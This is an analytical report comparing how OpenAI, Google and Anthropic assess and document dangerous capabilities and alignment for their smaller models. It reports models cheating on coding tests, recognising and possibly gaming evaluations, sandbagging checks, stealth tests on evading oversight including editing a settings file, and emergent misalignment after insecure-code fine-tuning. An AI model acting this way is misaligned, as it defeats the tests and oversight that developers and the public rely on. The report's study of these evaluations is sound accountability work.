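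Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior after release. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two models from the Chinese Qwen family. The researchers trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked each copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Training on insecure code made the answers less aligned in all four models, so the effect was not unique to GPT-4.1. Researchers have also used GPT-4.1 nano in experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data.

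### Could o3's card stand in for the missing one?

When OpenAI named o3 in May, it made a recognizable reliance argument. Public evidence supported Premise 1, that the reference model is below the threshold, since OpenAI had found that o3 did not reach High in any tracked category. Nobody outside the company could have checked this on April 14, because the o3 card came out two days later.

Premise 2 is that GPT-4.1 and its small versions are no more capable than o3 in any risk domain. OpenAI claimed only that GPT-4.1 was less capable in general. Its launch post compares GPT-4.1 with o1 and o3-mini, not o3, and the results are mixed. The full model scored 54.6% on SWE-bench, ahead of o3-mini's 49.3% and o1's 41.0%. OpenAI had attributed o3-mini's Medium rating for autonomy to this test. However, OpenAI reported that o3 set a new record on SWE-bench, and GPT-4.1 mini got less than half the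 full model's score. The premise is therefore probably true for programming, and very likely true for the two small models.

OpenAI published no comparison for biology or hacking. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI did not disclose the models' sizes, training data or training methods, so outsiders could not infer much from how the models were made. Some commentators guessed from o3's price and the date of its training data that o3 was GPT-4.1 with reasoning added. If they were right, OpenAI had a much stronger argument than the one it published.

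The point about modalities was correct but left out a new ability. All three models could take in a million tokens at once, about eight times as many as GPT-4o, and OpenAI advertised this for work on large codebases. Finding security flaws can also involve reading a lot of code. The longer input limit probably mattered little for nano, which did poorly on OpenAI's harder long-document tests, but a comparison of general intelligence doesn't show whether it mattered for the other two.

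There is no public evidence for premise 3, that testing effort was comparable. Under its framework, OpenAI runs automated dangerous-capability tests with preset warning scores on every covered model and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's reply to CyberScoop did not make clear whether GPT-4.1 had gone through this process, and "standard safety evaluations" could refer to just the kinds of tests on the hub.

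Premise 4, that safeguards are no weaker, looks false. GPT-4.1 resisted automated jailbreaks less well than o3 and cooperated more with misuse in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI was probably still right about catastrophic risk. It measures dangerous capabilities on versions that almost never refuse, so if GPT-4.1 really was weaker than o3 in every domain, it was below the High threshold even without safeguards. For everyday misuse, though, o3's card was a poor substitute for a GPT-4.1 card, because o3 was the better-behaved model.

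Small changes can affect everyday safety too. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of the model's answers. It did so after less than a week because its monitoring had detected more flagged content.

A few days later, OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer. In the release notes, OpenAI explained that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card for safety details. OpenAI could have published a similar note for GPT-4.1 in April, naming the reference model and adding the results of its automated dangerous-capability tests for all three sizes.

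## Gemini Flash: from relying on the Pro model's tests to a report of its own

OpenAI took a month to name o3 as the model that justified releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google now usually puts this kind of argument in the small model's own card on launch day. Between December 2025 and September 2026 it released five main Flash models, and the basis for its claims about dangerous capabilities kept changing:

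| Model | Date of card | Basis for the claim that it was below the critical levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 17, 2025 | Tests of Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | Tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus hacking tests of its own |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21, 2026 | Tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus hacking tests of its own |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | Its own tests in every area |
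| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | Tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash |

### Late documents in 2025

Google was slower to publish model cards a year earlier. It made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available in February 2025, but Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates that model's card April 15. This may be the date of an update, because the index gives only one date per card. Google also launched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in late March, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

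When the 2.5 Pro card appeared, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family." Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) contains the same policy and schedules the next full report for after the general release of the 2.5 series. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, pointed out that Google might then stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. Those versions can behave very differently from the original model.

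A report on a whole model family can also obscure a problem with one model. In automated tests that Google reported in spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash at following the company's content rules, by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on prompts with images. The later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the family as keeping "robust Safety metrics" while becoming much more helpful than the 2.0 and 1.5 models. Both statements could be true, but a business replacing 2.0 Flash with 2.5 Flash needed the direct comparison between those two models.

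Google did test these early Flash models for hacking ability, even though Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework promised regular tests only for its "most powerful" models. Google made 10 to 30 attempts at each challenge with 2.0 Flash and 200 with 2.5 Flash, compared with 100 for the larger 2.5 Pro. A challenge counts as solved if a single attempt succeeds, so 2.5 Flash had more chances than 2.5 Pro. For hacking at least, Google satisfied premise 3 of the reliance argument, that the developer tests the small variant with comparable effort.

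### Gemini 3 Flash and the coding score

Google published no such tests for Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind argued only that Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", without breaking this down by area of risk.

Google's own benchmark results don't fully support the claim. At launch, Google reported that Flash scored 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test that had largely determined o3-mini's autonomy rating, compared with 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Pro still scored higher on some tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, such as Humanity's Last Exam, with 37.5% to Flash's 33.7%.

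The coding result is weak evidence that Flash was more dangerous than Pro. The gap is about nine of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and could easily be chance. Fixing a described bug is also different from attacking a network, which involves finding a way in, building tools and staying hidden. But premise 2 covers each risk domain separately, and a general statement that Flash was "less capable" can't establish it when Flash matches Pro at programming. Programming skill probably helps most with hacking, so Google had a good reason to compare the two models in that area.

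Hacking was also the area where Pro came closest to the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes 12 hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional. Pro solved 11 of them, up from 6 for the 2.5 models, which put it past the alert threshold. Google concluded that Pro was still below the critical level because, in preliminary results, it could not complete any of 13 newer challenges that each simulate an entire attack. Running the same 25 challenges on Flash would have made the card much more convincing.

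Some of the evidence about Pro was itself indirect. Google ran its full set of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Pro and made only limited checks on the final one. The outside testing and the misalignment testing also used an earlier version. The one trial in a physical laboratory used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had reasons to think little had changed between the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, but the conclusion about Flash depends on all of this indirect evidence.

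Google was probably right that Flash was below the critical levels. Pro could not finish any of the full attacks, and a model roughly as good at programming probably would not finish many. However, readers cannot use the card to check whether Flash was below those levels.

### Gemini 3.5 and 3.6 Flash outscore their reference model

Google made a more careful argument for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model "excels at agents and coding" but argued that it had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance with respect to Frontier Safety" compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This argument is much closer to premise 2 because it concerns dangerous abilities rather than capability in general.

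This time Google also ran additional hacking tests on 3.5 Flash itself, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold for hacking. One of those models was 3.1 Pro, according to a passage from its card quoted by ConductAtlas. Google found 3.5 Flash to be below the critical level, but the 3.5 Flash card doesn't name the tests or give any scores.

In July, Google used nearly the same wording for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Constantin (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival*, reported that the flagship 3.5 Pro was still delayed. Google therefore had no newer Pro model to rely on, and used the five-month-old 3.1 Pro again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes 3.1 Pro as "the most generally capable model" at the time, but its benchmark table points the other way:

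| Test | 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (varied coding tasks) | 58.7% | 55.1% | 54.2% |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | 78.0% | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 63.9% | 49.7% | 42.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 83.0% | 78.4% | 76.2% |
| GDPVal-AA (knowledge work, Elo rating) | 1421 | 1349 | 965 |
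| GDM-MRCR (long documents, 128,000 tokens) | 91.8% | 77.3% | 84.9% |

3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten benchmarks, including three not shown here, and 3.5 Flash beat it on nine. Companies tend to choose benchmarks that suit the product they are launching, and this table has no direct test of biology or chemistry. Gemini 3.1 Pro may well have known more about both. But it is hard to see from these numbers why Google considered it the more capable model overall.

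The MLE-Bench result matters most here because Google's framework covers AI research. OpenAI had used the same benchmark when it rated o3-mini's autonomy. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 21 points higher than 3.1 Pro on MLE-Bench and four times as high on DeepSWE. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks to decide whether to run new dangerous-capability tests, and gains this large look like a reason to run them.

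Google wrote that there had been no material increase, and it reported additional tests only for hacking. It could reasonably make a different argument, that even a large increase left the model far from danger. To reach one of Google's critical levels for AI research, a model must be able to fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost. Gemini 3 Pro had been well below even the alert threshold for that level.

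The reference model's assessment was also out of date because Google added tracked capability levels to its framework in April 2026, two months after the 3.1 Pro card. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the change, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards. Google released 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash after the change, yet both cards report conclusions only about the critical levels. When a developer adds a threshold, it needs to test either the reference model or the small variant against it.

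### Gemini 3.7 Flash gets its own assessment

Google did this with its next Flash model, which came out 23 days after 3.6 Flash. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the company assessed the model under the new framework and found that it "did not reach any tracked or critical capability levels". The card has a table of results for each area and a link to a separate framework report.

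That report was not ready at launch, and Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of the card that it would be published "shortly". Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* announced that the model would immediately start running Gemini Spark, an agent that works around the clock for paying subscribers in more than 160 countries. Still, 3.7 Flash got more documentation than 3.1 Pro, the larger model whose tests Google had relied on to assess the two previous Flash models. In July, Google DeepMind listed a full framework report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

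**Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.** Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold. Experts tried to get its help with two harmful scenarios, and it gave them a modest advantage over searching the web. Some obtained accurate and actionable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google still put the model below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

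This is a clear change from Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached the alert threshold. Experts who tested Pro found that it mostly saved time by summarizing public information, and that its answers on biology and chemistry lacked the steps and detail needed to act on them. Some of the change could come from the tests, since Google revised its framework between the two assessments. Google had also recalibrated the alert threshold before testing Pro, so Pro was below the new threshold even though the older Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had been above the previous one.

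The card's explanation for the tracked level is harder to follow. Google ruled out that level because the model lacked the "actionable depth necessary to complete priority harm journeys". According to the next row, however, some experts got actionable information across the full journey. Google may have used different scenarios for the two levels, or may have judged that the experts supplied the missing depth themselves, but the table doesn't show which.

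**Cybersecurity.** The 3.7 Flash card reports only that the model reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and that Google continues to use safeguards. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had published the number of challenges solved, the number of attempts allowed (75 per challenge) and the tools available. It also disclosed that Pro had found unintended shortcuts on two of the 11 challenges it solved. Without a comparable score for 3.7 Flash, readers can't tell whether the model had started to complete the full simulated attacks that Pro always failed.

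**Harmful manipulation.** Google found that 3.7 Flash had some ability to influence people's beliefs and behavior in one-on-one conversations, but not enough to reach the alert threshold. It added that tests may understate what a determined user could achieve. The card doesn't give the size of the study. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had recruited 610 people online and measured whether a conversation changed their opinions or their willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition. It compared them with people who read flashcards with the same kinds of arguments.

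**AI research.** Gemini 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but could not chain them into a whole research project without human help. Google put the model below the alert threshold. The corresponding test of Gemini 3 Pro used five research-engineering tasks, with 16 attempts at each task and up to two hours per attempt.

Stealth and situational awareness are the abilities a model would need to work against its developer without getting caught. Stealth means getting around oversight, and situational awareness means working out and using the details of one's own circumstances. In one of Google's awareness challenges, a model has to notice that a settings file limits the length of its answers and then change the file. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

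Google found that 3.7 Flash was about as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro at stealth but better at situational awareness. It could tell when it was in a test, but it could not get around the test's restrictions. Google concluded that 3.7 Flash did not reach the tracked level.

Recognizing a test also makes it easier for a model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. When Google tested Gemini 3 Pro, it searched the transcripts for sandbagging and found none, though it did find several signs that Pro knew it was in an artificial environment. The table for 3.7 Flash lists no similar search, though one would have been more useful there because 3.7 Flash is more aware of being tested.

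### What the direct tests added

If Google had relied on 3.1 Pro again, it would still have concluded that the small model reached no critical level, but it would have missed that model's greater situational awareness. Premise 2 was false here in an area that Google tracks, and Google found out only by testing the small model. Google would probably also have missed the new alert for biological and chemical weapons, since the 3.5 and 3.6 Flash cards mention only the hacking alert.

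Gemini 3.6 Flash may also have been near or above the same alert threshold when Google released it. Google describes 3.7 Flash as based on that model, and the two scored 76% and 82% on LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks. Google strengthened its safeguards against biological, chemical and hacking misuse for 3.6 Flash, which would have reduced the risk either way, but it reported no direct biological or chemical tests of that model.

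Google's verdict on 3.7 Flash is not comparable with OpenAI's ratings because the companies set their thresholds differently. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Terra as High in both biology and hacking, although Terra scored 57 and 3.7 Flash 56 on a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A general index is also a poor guide to capability in either area.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash relies on another Flash model

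Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind wrote that 3.8 Flash had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the framework's areas compared with 3.7 Flash, which meant that a Flash model was now the reference model.

In one respect, this was the best reference model Google had used for a Flash release. It was recent, tested against the current framework and nearly the same model as the new one, so a comparison between them is easier to trust than one between Flash and a Pro model from five months earlier.

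However, Google had less room for error, because 3.7 Flash had passed alert thresholds for both hacking and biology. Google had cited the hacking alert as its reason for running extra tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash. The same reasoning applied to 3.8 Flash in both areas, but its card describes no extra tests in either and refers only to "our assessments".

Google also described the size of the improvement differently to customers. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai as promising "significant leaps" over 3.7 Flash in software engineering, agentic tasks and multi-step reasoning. A model can improve greatly at ordinary software work without becoming much better at hacking or AI research. But these skills overlap, so a developer that announces a leap in software work should publish some evidence that the model did not also improve at hacking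 and AI research.

On the same day, Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version specialized in finding and fixing security flaws. Pichai called this Flash variant Google's "most capable" cybersecurity model. It scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and in an internal Google test it found more than 70% of vulnerabilities across 20 programming languages.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* that Google limited Flash Cyber to governments. Restricting access is a safeguard and reduces the need for public documentation, but Google's index of model cards still had no entry for Flash Cyber in November. Bankston had warned in 2025 that a version tailored for cybersecurity might have no separate public card in the index.

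### Content safety from one Flash model to the next

Google has tested more consistently for everyday misbehavior. It ran automated content-safety tests on each of the five models and compared the results with those of the previous Flash model. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Lower is better on every measure except tone, which is how objectively a model words its refusals or its answers on sensitive topics.

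| Test | 3 Flash | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −3.1 | −3.9 | −1.35 | +1.17 | −0.4 |
| Safety in several languages | +0.1 | −2.6 | −5.45 | −0.48 | +5.4 |
| Image safety | −2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone | +3.8 | +8.9 | −3.31 | −0.47 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals | −10.4 | +0.8 | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.1 |

The largest safety regression is in 3.8 Flash, which did 5.4 points worse than 3.7 Flash across several languages. Google called this a slight regression. It is about as large as the improvement Google reported for 3.6 Flash, although the company updates its tests and warns against comparing scores between cards. Google offers 3.8 Flash in AI Mode, the chatbot-style part of its search engine, so the change could affect many people who don't write in English.

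Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and judged nearly all of the losses to be false alarms or not serious. Outsiders can't judge this well, because Google publishes only the changes. A five-point increase would mean something different for a model that used to break the rules 1% of the time than for one that broke them 20% of the time.

The rest of the documentation is hard to follow because the model cards refer readers to earlier cards. To find out what data Google used to train 3.8 Flash, a reader must go from its card to those of 3.7, 3.6 and 3.5 Flash, then to 3 Flash and finally to Gemini 3 Pro. The explanation of Google's content-safety policies is also in the Gemini 3 Pro card.

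### Flash-Lite and the cheaper Gemini 4 models

Google also publishes cards for Flash-Lite, its line of even cheaper models. The index has entries for the 2.0, 2.5, 3.1 and 3.5 versions. None of them had a full framework report on Google's list in July 2026.

The models' names can mislead readers about which larger model is relevant. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) was published two weeks after the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it describes Flash-Lite as based on the older Gemini 3 Pro. If Flash-Lite is far weaker than Pro in every area of risk, the argument for relying on Pro's tests is stronger for Flash-Lite than for Flash. A few automated tests would be enough to confirm that it is that much weaker.

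Google released its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on October 13, 2026, along with a model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with about 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report. It adds sections on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, on a program that gives trusted users special access, and on whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. It also has a much longer assessment of the risk that people could lose control of the model.

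Two cheaper Gemini 4 models followed in November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the first as Google's "daily driver for agentic workflows", and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised the second as offering frontier-level intelligence for complex coding at a lower cost. On November 23, 11 days after Hydrogen's release and five days after Neon's, Argon was still the only Gemini 4 model in Google's index of cards.

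This was unusual, because in the index the cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash and for Argon are dated the day each model came out. Google may have documented the two models elsewhere, or may consider them covered by the Argon report. If Google is relying on that report, it should at least publish its reasoning, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash, along with results for Hydrogen and Neon in any area where Argon reached an alert threshold.

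## Claude Haiku 4.5: a separate assessment that led to lighter safeguards

Direct tests led to a higher autonomy rating for o3-mini than for o1 and revealed new warning signs in Gemini 3.7 Flash. They can also show that a small model needs fewer safeguards. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 separately and released it in October 2025 with lighter safeguards than those on the company's two most recent larger models.

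Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, compares the model with Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from five months earlier. Anthropic advertised similar coding performance at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed, and better performance at some tasks, such as operating a computer. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that Haiku 4.5 was "largely as smart as Sonnet 4". Developers paid $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

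The scores support this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a product page that also describes older Haiku models, Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and matched Sonnet 4 at coding. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives the model a score of 143 on a general capability index, within a point of the two models Anthropic released in May 2025, Sonnet 4 and the larger Opus 4. But Anthropic had given Opus 4 stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4, so a general score could not show which safeguards Haiku 4.5 needed.

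### Anthropic's safety levels in 2025

Under the policy then in force, Anthropic assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) that determined its protections. Sonnet 4 was at ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger security against theft of the model's weights and filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To decide whether a model needed ASL-3, Anthropic mainly assessed whether it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. Anthropic also checked whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

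Anthropic's two latest models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, were both at ASL-3, so showing that Haiku 4.5 was weaker than both could not establish that it was safe at ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 reports that the company instead ran "rule-out" tests, meant to confirm that the model did not need the higher level, with Sonnet 4 as the main comparison.

### The tests that ruled out ASL-3

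| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| FigQA (reading scientific figures) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
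| SWE-bench Verified, hard problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Cybench (professional-level hacking challenges) | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Anthropic treats the first four rows as one test. Another biology test measures whether a model can help someone evade DNA-synthesis companies' screening of orders. Haiku 4.5 and the much larger Sonnet 4.5 both had top or nearly top marks on most of its five criteria. On the only criterion where models still scored far below the maximum, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50, slightly above Sonnet 4.5's 0.42.

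Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 was "clearly below" Sonnet 4 on three of the five biology tests, which overstates most of the differences. Haiku 4.5 trailed by only two to five points in three of the first four rows and led in the other. It also trailed by four points on virology troubleshooting. The gap was large only on the second long-form virology task.

On the first long-form task, Haiku 4.5 scored closer to Opus 4.1 (0.85), an ASL-3 model, than to Sonnet 4. Each long-form task has one part on designing genetic sequences and one on designing laboratory protocols, and the total scores match the product of the two part scores. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.88 and 0.87 on protocols, slightly better than Sonnet 4 both times. On sequences it scored 0.87 in one task and 0.19 in the other, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model was not reliable at sequence design. That is a fair reading, but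 someone planning an attack may need help only with the task at which the model succeeds.

The evidence on autonomy and hacking is easier to interpret. Haiku 4.5 scored well below Anthropic's 50% threshold on the hard software problems. The policy had no formal threshold for hacking, but Haiku 4.5 solved far fewer challenges than Sonnet 4. As a precaution, Anthropic also ran its tests for the next level, ASL-4, and Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on all of them.

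Readers can't fully check the conclusion on biology from this card, because Anthropic refers them to the Sonnet 4.5 card for the detailed thresholds. The launch post describes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as limited, but the card has test results only for biology.

### Fewer tests and fewer safeguards

Anthropic used only automated tests to set Haiku 4.5's safety level. It skipped trials that measure how much a model helps human participants, and sessions in which experts try to draw out dangerous knowledge. It ran only some of its hacking tests and gave low priority to tests on which models already scored near the maximum. Government partners tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release, but Anthropic did not arrange this for Haiku 4.5 because it did not consider the model at the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, describes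 "a very wide range of evaluations".

Anthropic also stood to gain from a low result. Safeguards cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledges that the company is still working to reduce false alarms from its hacking filters. A developer that treats a small model like its flagship has to apply the flagship's restrictions to it, and a separate assessment may show that some of them are unnecessary. This gives developers a commercial reason to test small models and publish the results. Google had less to gain from a separate assessment when it relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results for Flash, because Pro was itself below the critical levels.

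The same incentive can reward weak testing, because a developer that tests less thoroughly for dangerous abilities will find fewer of them and can justify lighter safeguards.

Anthropic took some precautions against this. It tested several versions of Haiku 4.5, including "helpful-only" ones that rarely refuse, and reported the scores of the version that did best on most tests, which did not differ significantly from the released version. It also counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. These choices largely satisfy premise 3 of the reliance argument, that the developer tests the small variant with comparable effort.

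Skipping human trials is reasonable when a model does badly on automated tests, since a model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through it. Skipping them is harder to defend when the automated tests give conflicting results, as they did on virology. Expert testers could have shown whether Haiku 4.5's high score on the first long-form task reflected a useful skill.

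Leaving out tests that models have already mastered can also mislead readers. These tests can't distinguish between strong models, but a top score doesn't rule out danger, and omitting such scores makes the remaining results look more reassuring.

Anthropic was probably right to choose ASL-2, given the ASL-4 results and the weak score on the second virology task. Much of its argument is that Haiku 4.5 was about as capable as Sonnet 4, so its case also depends on that model's classification being correct. Anthropic could have strengthened the case by deciding in advance which automated results would trigger tests with people. For example, it could have promised to bring in experts if Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 by a wide margin on any biology test.

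### Alignment: a better score and more awareness of tests

Anthropic also did a lighter alignment assessment. In the main test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an automated auditor that invented scenarios, talked to Haiku 4.5 and scored 830 conversations for behavior such as deceiving users, helping with misuse or trying to avoid being shut down.

In its launch post, Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 had a significantly lower overall rate of misaligned behavior than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1, and called it "by this metric, our safest model yet". Anthropic was more cautious in the system card, writing that the model was probably a slight improvement on Sonnet 4.5 but that it could not be confident in such a fine comparison.

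The problem was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In 9% of the conversations, Haiku 4.5 openly speculated that it was being tested, even after Anthropic had filtered out unrealistic scenarios. This rate was somewhat higher than Sonnet 4.5's and over three times Opus 4.1's. In an older version of the audit without the filter, Haiku 4.5's rate was over seven times Opus 4.1's. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and it may not write down its suspicions.

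Another set of tests gives a model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but Anthropic did not trust this outcome and withheld the full results because the model so often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score* reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had earned a perfect score on an alignment evaluation, but a perfect score is weak evidence of alignment if the models can tell that they are being tested.

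Anthropic had looked past Sonnet 4.5's behavior and examined its internal computations, but it did not do this for Haiku 4.5 because it wanted to reserve those researchers' time for frontier models. It argued that Haiku 4.5 was unlikely to be hiding urgent problems, partly because the similar Sonnet 4.5 had done well in that examination and in real use. Inferring one model's good behavior from another's is weaker than making the same kind of inference about capability, because a smaller model is usually less capable than a larger relative but not necessarily better behaved. Anthropic's other argument, that Haiku 4.5 was less capable of causing harm, is stronger. In a test of whether models could secretly complete a harmful side task, Haiku 4.5 succeeded only occasionally, and when it reasoned in writing, it usually revealed what it was doing.

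The small model's other results were mixed:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to forbidden requests | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Cheating on coding tasks that invite it | 6% | 1% | 14% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 30% | 53% | 80% |
| Social-bias questions with a clear answer, accuracy | 71.2% | 82.2% | 90.7% |
| Resisting hidden instructions while using a computer, no filters | 72.2% | 78.0% | not reported |
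| The same test with filters | 92.4% | 82.6% | not reported |

Haiku 4.5 was worse at resisting hidden instructions than the model it was compared with until filters were added, which made it the better of the two. Customers judging the model's safety therefore need results both with and without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

Haiku 4.5 was also slightly more willing than Haiku 3.5 to discuss weapons science. When asked how to synthesize the smallpox virus, Haiku 3.5 refused, while Haiku 4.5 gave warnings followed by a theoretical outline. Anthropic judged the outline far too general to be dangerous and promised to make refusals more consistent. But ASL-3 filters are meant to catch this kind of request, so a model without them depends more on its own refusals.

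### Haiku 5.5 and the current policy

Anthropic replaced Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 on October 7, 2026. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) lists the new model's price as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the old price. The same text uses about 1.25 times as many tokens with the new model, which offsets a little of the saving.

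With Haiku 5.5, Anthropic again tested the small model directly and gave it lighter safeguards than its larger models, this time against hacking. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a pre-release version completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5 and 46.1% for Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic ran its hacking tests with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In another test, Haiku 5.5 used known flaws in part of the Chrome browser to run its own code in 4 of 410 attempts.

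Haiku 5.5 was far behind Sonnet 5.5 at hacking but fairly close to it at office work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports that the model scores 1620 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, compared with 1840 for Sonnet 5.5 and 735 for Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic had relied on general benchmarks like this one instead of the hacking tests, it would have had little basis for giving Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 different safeguards.

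A separate assessment led to lighter safeguards for Haiku 5.5 than for the current large models. They allow more defensive security work than Sonnet 5.5's but still block penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They are stricter than Haiku 4.5's because Haiku 5.5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws. It beat Sonnet 5, a larger model from June, on the ExploitGym test.

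Pogorelec also reports that Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. It refused about 82.6% of harmful computer-use requests, more than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. It did worse than Haiku 4.5 in long conversations about weapons when used through the API without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer normally provides. Anthropic advises API developers to add their own safeguards.

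Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now classifies models by specific abilities, using the ASL names for groups of protections. For example, it treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not with new ones (CB-2). Anthropic says the current version took effect on July 8, 2026. Because the policy requires a new risk analysis only for significantly more capable models, a Haiku model will rarely need one.

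Small models also get little space in the company-wide reports. In the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on models other than the two most capable is about a page long. Most of the public evidence about a smaller model therefore has to come from the tests Anthropic publishes when it releases that model. These tests can reveal problems even in a model that is not at the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes the model as less capable than the company's best, and describes its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

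## GPT-5.6 Luna and its successors: small models rated High for dangerous capability

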